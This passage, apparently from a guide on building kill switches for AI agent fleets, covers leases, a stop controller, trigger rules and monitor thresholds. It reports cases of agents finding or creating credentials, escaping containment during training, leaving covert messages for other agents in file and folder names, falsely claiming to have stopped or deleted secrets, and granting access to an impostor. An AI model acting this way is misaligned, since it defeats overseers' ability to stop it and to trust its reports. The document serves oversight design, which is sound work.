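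Automatic renewal shows only that the controller is running. A company that wants the fleet to run only while someone is on duty can add a longer lease that a supervisor renews at the start of each shift. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes a similar arrangement for outside suppliers who work in a customer's account. Their access expires automatically after the approved period, and the customer can end it sooner.

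A lease can also lapse between the two halves of a transfer. The program that finishes or reverses interrupted jobs needs its own lease, so that it can still work after the agents' leases have lapsed.

### Permissions an agent must not hold

An agent with the wrong permissions can undo a stop or escape it. The operator should deny it permission to do any of the following:

- change the stop, including the gate's settings and approval marks, the lease controller, the firewall rules and the agent's own privileges
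- edit or delete the logs that show what it did
- switch off its monitors, change their thresholds or read their credentials
- issue credentials, create accounts or give other programs permissions
- start copies of itself, whether as processes, containers or rented machines
- create schedules, automatic retries or standing instructions that persist after its run ends

In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding every request to delete log records until a person approves it.

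A permission may let an agent escape a stop even if its name doesn't suggest this. Microsoft lists eight permissions that let their holder create agent identities or the accounts and templates behind them. One is the general permission to read and change user accounts, which a company might give to an agent that helps new employees set up their email. An agent may also get the effect of a forbidden permission indirectly. For example, if it can edit a file that a deployment program runs, it can start copies of itself without having permission to start anything.

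Some agents have legitimate reasons to schedule work or start sub-agents. A billing agent that needs to send a late-payment notice at 6 p.m. can use a scheduler that the operator controls. The scheduler records the agent's run number and submits the notice to the gate at 6 p.m., so stopping the run also blocks the notice. The harness can likewise start sub-agents under the parent's run number, giving each a registered identity and no more access than the parent has.

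### Credentials that nobody listed

Revoking the keys issued to an agent does not disable keys that it finds during a run, perhaps in a configuration file or an old support message, or keys that it creates. In July, OpenAI's test agents both found and created keys.

A program can also exploit the delay in revocation. Leon cites researcher Eduard Agavriloae's finding that deleted AWS access keys kept working for about four seconds, during which they could be used to create new credentials. Software can easily make a call in that time, though a person would struggle to.

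The operator should therefore revoke the agents' credentials and cut their network access, including access to internal services, at the same time. Cutting network access blocks all calls from the agents' machines, whatever key they use, but it does not block the use of a key that an agent has already sent elsewhere. The operator should then search each issuer's records for credentials created since the run began and revoke those too.

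The network cut has to last at least as long as the slowest revocation takes. Leon advises treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation and watching for use of the key during that time. An operator who restores network access after ten minutes could leave the agents with a key that still works.

### How slow a stop may safely be

How fast a stop must work depends on how much irreversible harm the agents can do each minute. Dividing the largest loss the company can accept by the possible loss per minute gives the time available to notice the fault and stop the agents.

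Suppose the billing company can tolerate losing £10,000. In normal work, about three of the fleet's 400 writes a minute are refunds, but a fault could turn every write into a £40 refund. The company would then lose £16,000 a minute and reach its limit in under 38 seconds. If someone takes five minutes to notice, the company will already have lost £80,000, however quickly the stop then works.

Now suppose the payment provider limits the fleet's credential to five refunds a minute, worth £200 in total. The company would then have 50 minutes before its losses reached its £10,000 limit. If it took five minutes to notice the problem and the token took another five to expire, it would lose at most £2,000. With a 60-minute token, the maximum loss would be £13,000. The provider has to enforce the rate limit, because a limit set at the gate would not apply to calls that bypass the gate.

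A later commit point has a similar effect. If the company can cancel pending refunds in bulk for an hour, it loses no money as long as it stops the agents and cancels the refunds within that hour. But an agent that can read customer records and send emails can disclose data that nobody can recall, so a slow stop is safe for a read-only agent only if it has no way to send the data out.

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A fleet that can issue unlimited refunds does not fit that advice, no matter how quickly it can be stopped. Tighter permissions delay some legitimate work. With a limit of five refunds a minute, some customers would have to wait on a day with unusually many duplicate payments. The company can reduce those delays by letting a supervisor raise the limit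 for a set period, as long as the agents cannot raise it themselves.

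## Building one action that stops everything in scope

If every write by the billing fleet becomes a £40 refund, the company reaches its £10,000 limit in under 38 seconds. If the person on duty has to end the 20 agents one at a time, at 15 seconds each, the last agent stops after five minutes. By then the fleet has made 1,050 more writes, worth £42,000. If the person instead closes the gate once, only the 13 or so calls already in transit go through, worth about £520. One action by the person on duty should therefore trigger software that stops the whole fleet.

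Machine builders already follow this rule. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international design standard for emergency stops (ISO 13850), requires that a single human action start the stop and that nobody has to weigh the stop's effects before deciding to press. The designer has to weigh them in advance, so that pressing is safe at any moment.

EU law imposes a similar duty on firms whose programs trade on exchanges. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine switches and procedures instead of using one unified program, as long as a single decision withdraws all the orders or any subset of them.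 An operator of agents can likewise have one button run several separate scripts.

Article 12 is an incomplete model for agents because it covers only orders that a firm has already submitted. A program that is still running could submit new orders a moment later, and the regulation covers switching off the program elsewhere, in its rules on testing. Exchanges also let firms cancel waiting orders, whereas an e-mail tool usually can't recall a message. A stop for agents therefore has to first block new effects.

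### The sequence behind the button

The button sends one command to a stop controller, a small program outside the agents with its own machine, network path and credentials. The controller then does the following:

1. It tells the gate to refuse every new effect from the agents in scope.
2. It blocks relaunch by disabling automatic restarts, scheduled runs, new copies and new logins.
3. It revokes the agents' credentials.
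4. It cuts their network access, including the link to the model, and leaves open only the path for logs.
5. It suspends the agents' processes and sub-agents, copies their memory and ends them.
6. It preserves the remaining evidence by locking the logs, suspending automatic deletion, and copying the queues and the gate's records.
7. It reports what has stopped and what it cannot confirm.

The gate comes first because it acts on all 20 agents at their next call. Blocking relaunch has to come before revoking credentials, because a harness that can still log in will obtain new ones, and before ending the processes, because server software may restart them. The revocation requests go out before the network cut in case a badly written firewall rule also cuts off the controller. Ending the processes comes late because it destroys their memory, and by then they can change little beyond their own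 machines.

The controller should start each step without waiting for the previous one to finish. Revocation can take minutes, so the controller sends the request and goes straight to the next step. A failed step must not delay the others. The controller can issue the first four commands within a second.

ISO 13850 adds that an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing fire. The billing fleet's equivalents are the program that finishes or reverses interrupted jobs and the alarm that calls staff. Both need their own identities so that the shutdown sequence leaves them running.

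The final report cannot rely on what the agents say about themselves. Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe an agent that declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. It also claimed to have deleted a secret that was still recoverable. The controller should instead use outside records and test requests. Ten seconds after a stop at 14:00:00, its report might read:

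- **Gate:** closed, with no effect released since 14:00:00.
- **Calls in transit:** 13, of which the provider's ledger shows 11 as executed. Two unconfirmed.
- **Processes:** all 20 agents ended. One sub-agent has not responded.
- **Payment key:** revocation requested, but a test request still succeeds.
- **Late-payment notices at the mailing service:** still scheduled for 18:00. Telephone the service.

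A single green light would hide the last four entries. The report should count something as running until the controller has evidence that it has stopped.

### A stop that stays in force

The stop button should set a fixed state, "closed", rather than work as a toggle. In an emergency, two people may press it at once or one person may press it repeatedly, and a toggle would reopen the gate on the second press. Repeating the command should leave alone anything already closed and retry whatever failed. It must not overwrite the saved evidence or make the finishing program reverse the same debit twice. If someone stops agent 7 and a colleague then stops the fleet, the wider stop should apply, and a later press for agent 7 alone should not narrow it.

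Under ISO 13850, a stop remains in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may work on the stopped operations until then. Engineers call this latching. Ordinary server software can undo a stop by starting agents automatically. A deployment program that counts 19 agents where it expects 20 starts another one, and a scheduler launches the evening run even if someone stopped the agents that afternoon. Every program that can start an agent should check the latch first, and the gate should refuse any agent that starts anyway. The latch must survive a reboot and must not expire on its own.

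The standard also separates resetting from starting, so releasing the button must not start the machine. If one click did both, all 20 agents would resume at 400 writes a minute before anyone had tested a single refund. According to a summary of the standard, ISO also requires the instructions to include inspecting the machine before the reset.

The stop must also work during an outage, which the agents may have caused. OpenAI's test agents, for example, made the company's package store unavailable. If the stop button is a web page behind the company's usual login service, nobody can use it when that service fails. The controller needs its own login, and the gate should reserve capacity for stop commands so that a flood of tool calls cannot delay them. EU trading firms must check each year that their kill functionality withstands twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.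 Applied to agents, that standard would mean testing the stop at 800 writes a minute for a fleet that peaked at 400.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request when the member is technically unable to do so. The billing company can ask its payment provider for the same service and agree in advance who may call and how the provider will verify the caller. If the controller has also failed, the fleet's 30-second leases expire and the gate blocks further writes.

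### Scopes and the identities behind them

A stop that always halts everything makes people hesitate. ISO 13850 gives each emergency stop device a span of control, a section of the machinery that the designer fixes in advance. The billing company can prepare these:

| Scope | What must identify it | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Run number and effect key | One refund looks doubtful |
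| One session | Run number | The agent has misunderstood one complaint |
| One agent | The agent's own identity | Agent 7 is paying the wrong people |
| One kind of effect | A label on every tool that can cause it | Refunds are wrong, but e-mails are fine |
| The fleet | A label shared by the 20 agents | The fault lies in a shared prompt or model, or nobody knows the cause |
| The whole account | The company's account with the provider | Someone has stolen keys; this also stops the web shop |

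CQG's *Emergency Controls* help page describes a trading screen, built to meet the EU rule, that lets a user cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm after a confirmation step. Such filters are useful when the operator has time to think, but the fleet stop should work on one press, with no filters or confirmation. If the operator is unsure how far a fault extends, it is safer to stop the fleet and release the unaffected agents later.

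Operators can limit a shutdown to a given scope only if they collected the data that identifies what falls within it before the emergency. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not effectively verify its users' nationality, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Its other models remained available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

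Anthropic could separate these two models from its others because it knew which model each customer was using, but it had no equivalent information about nationality. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nobody could have checked the nationality of hundreds of millions of people in under five hours. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, so leaving even one foreign national connected was a legal risk. When an operator lacks identity data and missing someone could have serious consequences, it has to cut off everyone it cannot rule out.

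The billing company could face a smaller version of this problem if it discovers that its agents miscalculate refunds for business customers. If each request to the gate carries the customer type, the operator can block those refunds and let the others continue. Otherwise, the operator has to stop all refunds. Under the trading regulation, a firm must likewise always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can withdraw orders effectively.

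The harness or the identity service should attach these labels, because a model could get them wrong. Some labels aren't worth collecting. Checking every user's nationality, for example, would burden millions of people and create a sensitive database just to narrow a stop that might never happen. The company should list the divisions it is likely to need, such as customer type, country, prompt version and model, and accept that stopping any other group will mean stopping a wider one.

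### A safe state for each tool

ISO 13850 requires the machine to stop without creating new hazards or needing further intervention, using a predetermined shutdown sequence if necessary. For the billing agents, the designer could prepare two safe states for each tool, one for ordinary mistakes and one for suspected theft.

| Tool | Safe state after an ordinary fault | Safe state if theft is possible |
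|---|---|---|
| Invoice lookup | Reading may continue | No reading |
| Refund | No new refunds; requests wait for a clerk | The same, and the company asks the provider to freeze pending refunds |
| Customer e-mail | Nothing goes out; drafts remain for a clerk | The same, with all links and account details in the drafts under review |
| Invoice correction (cancel, then reissue) | One valid invoice; the finishing program reissues the old one if necessary | The job stays half-finished and the account is locked |
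| Late-payment notice | No notices and no late fees | The same |

The measure in the last row protects customers from harm caused by the stop. For example, a customer whose refund is waiting for a clerk should not receive a late fee on the disputed invoice. Staff also need a deadline for each waiting job, because a job that can safely wait overnight may cause harm if it waits a week.

### Products on sale

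Several vendors sell an "AI kill switch". The descriptions below come from the vendors, and the news articles that repeat them report no independent tests.

Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. So that the product can find the right agent, customers have to register each one with a unique ID, according to MuleSoft's documentation. MuleSoft also tells them to include that ID, and the identity of the person the agent is acting for, in the agent's tokens. Customers apply the protection to each model proxy separately, so an agent that reaches a model by another route may escape it.

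CrowdStrike claims its product can stop an agent, prevent it from relaunching and cut its network access, which covers much of the sequence above. Accounts differ on where the stop acts. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* repeats the claim that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, while TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that the product first blocks execution at the gateway and will "soon" do so on the machine itself. JetStream Security emphasises narrow scope, claiming in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* that its switch revokes one agent's access, leaves the others working and can be reversed.

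Okta, an identity company, says on its help page that its kill switch is manual. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server separately. Existing tokens keep working until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. A buyer would have to automate all of these steps to stop an agent with one action.

### Who may press

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button beside the escalator. Perez recounts that surveillance video shows riders passing the man for more than 20 minutes, until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. He died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about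 12 people walked past before someone called for help, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

Two riders briefly pulled at him but did not press the button. On 31 July a woman's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station, and another rider pressed the button, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). The video cannot show why the earlier riders did not press it. But they needed no permission or expertise to do so, which suggests that a clearly marked control open to anyone does not ensure that someone will use it.

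A clerk who sees a strange refund may likewise assume that someone more senior has noticed. The company should make one person on each shift responsible for pressing the stop button, and promise not to punish staff for mistaken stops made in good faith. The button should be on the screen where clerks already check refunds.

In the opposite failure, a case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent deleted its files and gave a stranger administrator access because he was using its owner's display name. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approving agents' actions, the stranger opened a private channel, and the agent judged from his name and tone that he was the owner.

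Asking an agent to check more carefully would not solve this. Another agent in the study asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but the stranger who had requested the reset gave both answers. Two more agents received an e-mail warning that their owner's account had been taken over, and they checked by asking that account. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably authenticate an order because it receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

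The stop controller should therefore authenticate the command, and the command should never pass through the model. A clerk's workstation already has a verified login, so the clerk can still send an authenticated stop command with one click. As a backup, the company can install a physical button in a room that only staff can enter.

Most of the damage in the display-name case came from deleting files and transferring access, and stopping an agent requires neither. A stop command should therefore authorise only a stop. An impostor who got past authentication could then interrupt the work, but could not take over the agent or destroy its records.

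For the billing fleet, any clerk, supervisor or engineer on the team should be able to stop a request, an agent or all 20 agents without anyone else's approval. A smaller group should hold the account-wide stop, because it also takes down the web shop. Someone outside the billing team should also be able to stop the fleet, since the team may be reluctant to halt its own work. EU trading firms have to give their compliance staff either direct access to the kill functionality or constant contact with the people who have it. Customers should not be able to stop the fleet, but a message disputing a refund can put that refund on hold.

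Restarting should have stricter rules than stopping, because a mistaken restart renews the harm while a mistaken stop mainly causes delay. At least two people should approve a restart, each through a separately verified login. They should also see the gate's own record of what will restart, since *Approve What, Exactly?* cites reports of agents that misdescribed pending actions to their approvers.

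### The switch as a target

A control that lets any clerk halt all refunds is an attractive target for an extortionist or an angry employee. The stop controller is a more serious target, because it can reach every agent's processes and credentials. If the controller could also create keys or start programs, an attacker who took it over could do far more than stop the fleet.

To limit the controller's power, the company should let it disable keys but not read or create them, and end processes but not start them. Resetting a stop should require a separate system with separate credentials. With these limits, an attacker who controls the stop can still cause an outage, but the latch and the saved queues keep the work recoverable. The controller should also record who pressed the button, so that the company can revoke an abuser's access without removing everyone else's.

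Making the button harder to press would reduce sabotage, but it would also delay every genuine stop. If a second approval took two minutes, the faulty fleet could pay out £32,000 in that time. A malicious stop of the same length would delay about 800 writes. The billing company has to be able to handle that kind of outage anyway, because the gate or the payment provider could fail without an attacker.

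The argument is weaker where stopping is dangerous. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. Halting an agent that schedules ambulances could lead to deaths. Such a system needs a fallback for when the agent stops, like dispatchers working from a current list. If the operator cannot provide one, stopping everything in scope may need two people, but one person should still be able to block a single doubtful action.

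## Writing the trigger conditions before deployment

A trigger condition is a rule, written before the agents start work, that states which observation leads to which stop. It helps settle in advance when a clerk who may stop all 20 billing agents with one press should do so. Without such a rule, a company can let a fault continue even when it has a written limit, staff who see the system exceed it, and the means to disconnect the system. This happened for 45 minutes at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, on 1 August 2012.

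### A limit with no stop attached

Knight used an automated router that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders without checking how many shares Knight had already traded, turning 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

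The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit. Knight's positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so at an even pace they would have passed that limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so the orders continued. The firm's main risk display gave no automatic alerts, so a person had to watch it. It also did not show the limits, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from because the account mixed positions from several sources.

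Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected, and one attempted fix spread the fault to the seven working servers by removing the new code from them. The SEC concluded that these employees needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

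Knight was capable of building an automatic halt, since one of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. But if ordinary business sometimes took the account past its $2 million limit, a halt at that figure would have interrupted healthy trading, and Knight would first have had to find a better one.

### The argument for deciding in advance

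The case for written rules has four premises:

1. Once harm begins, there is little time to decide.
2. The people on duty bear the visible cost of a false stop, while the cost of a missed stop comes later and falls mostly on others.
3. People who see unfamiliar behaviour tend to find an innocent explanation for it.
4. A company can test a rule before it needs it, but cannot test a judgement that nobody has made yet.

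A decision made calmly before deployment should be better than one made during an incident if these are true, but each is only partly true.

Knight had little time to react, and a billing fleet that can lose £10,000 in 38 seconds would leave people no time to weigh evidence. But OpenAI had 14 days between the alert of 27 June and the first theft of data from Hugging Face, and its staff used some of that time to decide against stopping. Lack of time is therefore a reason to put automatic limits on fast effects such as payments, but not to take slower decisions away from people.

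The premise about blame is an inference from incentives, and neither Knight's case nor OpenAI's settles it. A supervisor who halts 20 agents unnecessarily has to explain the backlog that afternoon. If the supervisor waits and the company loses money, the loss may not appear in the accounts for days, and several other people will also have failed to act. A written rule gives the supervisor a way to justify a halt. But the managers who write the rules are also biased against halting, because their department loses output whenever the agents stop. Someone outside the billing team, such as the finance director, should therefore approve the thresholds.

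There is better evidence that people explain warnings away, although they also overlook them. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails naming the router and an error in the old code. Staff did not generally read such messages, and nobody acted on them. The incident at OpenAI in September 2026 is a closer example of people explaining a warning away. The monitors had flagged a model that reached the internet during training, and a person had acknowledged the alert, but the automatic shutdown failed. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Apparently some staff thought the run might be harmless because it had not been stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two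 and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

When real trouble is rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Innocent explanations are therefore usually correct, which makes them tempting. A rule written before deployment can account for how much harm a wrong guess would do, which someone looking for the most likely explanation may overlook.

A company can replay a rule against last month's logs and count how often it would have stopped the agents. It can also test people's judgement with drills, but a drill covers one shift and one scenario, while a replay covers every hour in the logs. Neither method reveals a missing rule. Before the incident, Knight's compliance department had led a review that mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

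Fixed, automatic rules therefore make sense where harm is fast and easy to measure. Where the evidence is ambiguous, it makes sense for a person to decide, with a deadline and a default that applies if they miss it, so that uncertainty does not delay the response.

### What a rule has to contain

Perez separates the question of what evidence justifies a stop from the question of who may order it, and adds a third, whose knowledge counts. A rule that someone can apply at night has to answer all three. It needs seven entries, shown here for a limit on refunds:

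- the observation: the value of the refunds that the gate releases
- the threshold: more than £800
- the time window: any 60 seconds
- the scope: refunds by all 20 agents
- the type of stop: a hold, so that refunds wait and other work continues
- who decides: the gate, without asking anyone
- what happens if nobody answers: the refunds stay on hold and the alarm goes to the next person on the list

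Knight's $2 million limit had an observation and a threshold but lacked a stop and a person to order one.

The trigger should be an observation that the agent cannot alter and that two people would judge the same way, such as "one connection to an address that is not on the list." "Suspicious activity" is too open to interpretation, because the clerk who has to apply it may be looking for an innocent explanation.

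Outsiders may also see the problem first, as Hugging Face did in July. The billing company's rules should therefore count a phone call from the payment provider as an observation, and should include a number to call back and the name of the person who takes the call.

### Six rules for the billing agents

The thresholds below are for the hypothetical fleet. A real company would have to set its own from its records.

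| Rule | Observation and threshold | Time window | Scope and type of stop | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | Refunds exceed £800, or £10,000 | One minute for £800; one hour for £10,000 | Hold on all refunds by the fleet | The gate | Refunds stay on hold |
| Boundary | An agent tries an unlisted address or credential | Once is enough | Full stop for that agent and its sub-agents; for the fleet if the attempt succeeds | The stop controller | The stop stays in force |
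| Coordination | An agent leaves a message for other agents where the design provides no such channel | Once is enough | Hold on all writes by the fleet | The gate imposes the hold; a supervisor has 10 minutes to clear it | Full stop for the fleet |
| Session alarm | A monitor flags one session, or a second session as well | One hour for the second | Hold on the flagged session; on the fleet's writes after the second alarm | The gate imposes the hold; a clerk has 15 minutes to clear it | The flagged session ends; a fleet hold stays |
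| Lost monitoring | Logs or monitor results are missing or late | One minute, then five | Hold on refunds after one minute; on all writes after five | The gate | The hold stays in force |
| Discretionary stop | Someone on the team cannot explain what the agents are doing | Two minutes | Any scope; the fleet if unsure | Any clerk, supervisor or engineer | The stop stays in force |

The fleet normally issues about three £40 refunds a minute, worth £120 in total. The one-minute limit is 20 refunds, which independent complaints would almost never reach by chance. If a fault turned every write into a refund, the fleet would reach the limit in three seconds. The gate counts each refund before releasing it, so calls in transit cannot push the loss above £800.

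The hourly limit is meant to catch slower faults. Refunds of £700 a minute would never trip the one-minute limit, but they would total £42,000 in an hour. The hourly limit of £10,000 would stop them after about 14 minutes, and it is still above the usual £7,200. A legitimate surge in refunds could exceed either limit, for instance if the payment provider charged hundreds of customers twice. A supervisor would then check a few refunds and raise the limit for a set period.

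The boundary rule stops the agent after a single attempt to reach an unlisted address, because a billing agent has no legitimate reason to contact one. Some software libraries contact outside servers to check for updates, so the developers have to find and disable these checks in testing, or the rule will stop agents that have done nothing wrong.

The coordination rule covers the whole fleet because any agent may have read the message. For example, billing agents might all have access to the notes on a customer's account, which are meant for clerks. A person or a monitor has to distinguish a normal note, such as one saying that the customer prefers e-mail, from one that tells other agents how to get a refund past the gate. The rule therefore starts with a hold, and the full stop follows only if the supervisor does not clear it.

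Late monitoring results count as missing ones, because a display may lag most when the agents are busiest, as Knight's did.

The discretionary stop covers everything the other five conditions leave out. Someone can use it without proof of a problem if they have tried for two minutes to explain the agents' behaviour and failed. Without the time limit, people could keep looking for an explanation and delay the stop.

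### How likely trouble has to be

An alarm from a monitor is evidence of trouble but rarely proof of it. How strong the evidence has to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that something is wrong. If something is wrong, stopping averts a loss L. If nothing is wrong, stopping costs C in delayed work and staff time. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of p × L, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Stopping is cheaper when

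p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L).

L includes only the losses that the stop can still prevent. If half the money is already gone when the alarm sounds, L is halved and the threshold rises.

The next step is to work out how much an alarm raises p. Suppose the billing agents also do larger jobs, such as correcting a month's invoices for a business customer, and each job has its own session. One session in 10,000 is harmful, perhaps because an attacker has planted instructions in an invoice. The monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful sessions and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million sessions, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 90 in roughly 1,090, or about 8.3 per cent.

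Suppose wrongly ending a session costs £2,000, because staff have to redo the job, and a harmful session costs £200,000. The company should then end a session when the probability of harm is above 2,000 ÷ 202,000, or about 1 per cent. If a session that sets off an alarm has an 8.3 per cent chance of being harmful, the company should end it, even though about 11 of every 12 such stops will be false. Stopping costs about £1,800 per alarm on average, while waiting costs about £16,500.

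If stopping all 20 agents by mistake costs £40,000 and the danger is still a £200,000 loss from one session, the threshold is 40,000 ÷ 240,000, or 16.7 per cent, and one alarm does not justify the stop. Holding the session while a clerk looks at it might cost only £50, so it needs much less evidence.

| Intervention | Cost if nothing is wrong | Threshold | Does one alarm (8.3%) justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
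| Hold the session | £50 | 0.025% | Yes |
| End the session | £2,000 | 1% | Yes |
| Stop the fleet | £40,000 | 16.7% | No |

The fleet calculation changes if the cause could be something the agents share, such as their prompt. The loss might then be 20 times larger, at £4 million, and the threshold would fall back to about 1 per cent. But p would have to be the probability that the whole fleet is affected, and one alarm from one session is weak evidence of that.

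A second alarm is stronger evidence of a problem than the first. If each job takes an hour, the fleet runs 20 sessions an hour and a false alarm occurs about once in 50 hours, so two in the same hour are unlikely to be a coincidence. They may still have a harmless common cause, such as a new invoice format that confuses the monitor. The session rule therefore puts a hold on the fleet's writes after the second alarm, which disrupts less work than a full stop.

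These results depend heavily on how common harmful sessions are, and nobody knows that before deployment. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, a session that sets off the alarm has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being harmful. That is just under the threshold for ending a session, but far above the threshold for a hold. A company without records should therefore start with holds, count how many flagged sessions turn out to be harmful, and then decide whether to end sessions automatically.

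Companies can also underestimate C by forgetting the restart. OpenAI describes an incident where a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that allocates computing capacity to models. Other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the system made all the changes at once and took several of the programs that run models out of service, which disrupted customers for about 30 minutes. The billing company would have to include checking its queues in C for every stop that lets work pile up.

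Averages are a poor guide to losses that a company could not survive. If a missed stop would cost £200,000, a firm with £150,000 in the bank should stop the agent well below the calculated threshold, because it would not stay in business long enough to make up the loss over the next million sessions.

### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI's responders had no rule to apply on 27 June. The company published one on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

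The rule changes what happens when people are unsure. In June, the staff on call could let the run continue without showing that it was safe. If OpenAI had classed the agents' use of the package store to move through the network as a critical violation, the new rule would have required staff to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false. They could not have shown this, because they had already confirmed what the agents were doing.

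Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the teams must "immediately pause" a run they cannot clear. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, because it says only that it expects them to pause, and people can fail to do what a company expects. The half-hour after the alert is also only part of the delay, since OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. A pause could therefore come an hour after the first sign, and the billing fleet would make 24,000 writes in that hour. Such a rule suits research runs in a closed environment better than agents that move money.

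The rule first covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. It estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

OpenAI's technical report, published later in August, adds a plan for triggers graded by severity. It names three kinds of behaviour that may call for escalation:

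- attempts to get around a boundary
- unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs
- getting around another organisation's security controls

The plan is to assign a response to each severity level and decide who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. For training runs, OpenAI intends to set separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run, and correcting it before the next run. It was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page within a short time, which would supply the last of the seven entries.

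The September incident tested these arrangements within weeks. The run continued for about two hours beyond the half-hour allowed for clearing an alert. The automatic stop did not work and, judging by OpenAI's account of the confusion, staff had no clear instructions for that case. A rule with an automatic stop should therefore name someone to check that the agents have stopped and to stop them by hand if they have not. The Tribune reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

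In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central stop for its research systems. The company's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue, so stopping a job no longer relies on the job to end itself. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitors now either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

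The 35 seconds that OpenAI's kill switch takes begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop a job, so the thresholds for that decision now matter more than the switch's speed. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or how many false alerts led to a stop. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot judge whether the company stops jobs too readily or too late.

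### Behaviour that no rule describes

People who write rules after an incident tend to cover only that incident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. As the SEC observes, Knight did not consider more broadly whether its controls could prevent erroneous orders from any system, and ten months later a different system sent millions of them.

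Before OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, its agents left messages for one another in files. Afterwards, they put the messages in folder names. A rule against message files would have missed the later messages, even though the agents were doing the same thing.

Rules therefore last longer when they describe effects and boundaries instead of methods. The refund limit applies whether the cause is a bad prompt, a thief or a bug, and the boundary rule applies to any unlisted address, however the agent reaches it. Some harmful actions still break none of these rules. A billing agent could put one customer's bank details into a permitted e-mail to another customer, without spending money or crossing a boundary. Only a monitor that reads the e-mail, or a clerk who uses the discretionary stop, would catch that. After each unexpected incident, the company should add to its rules and consider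 what else the same weakness would allow.

### Stops that people learn to avoid

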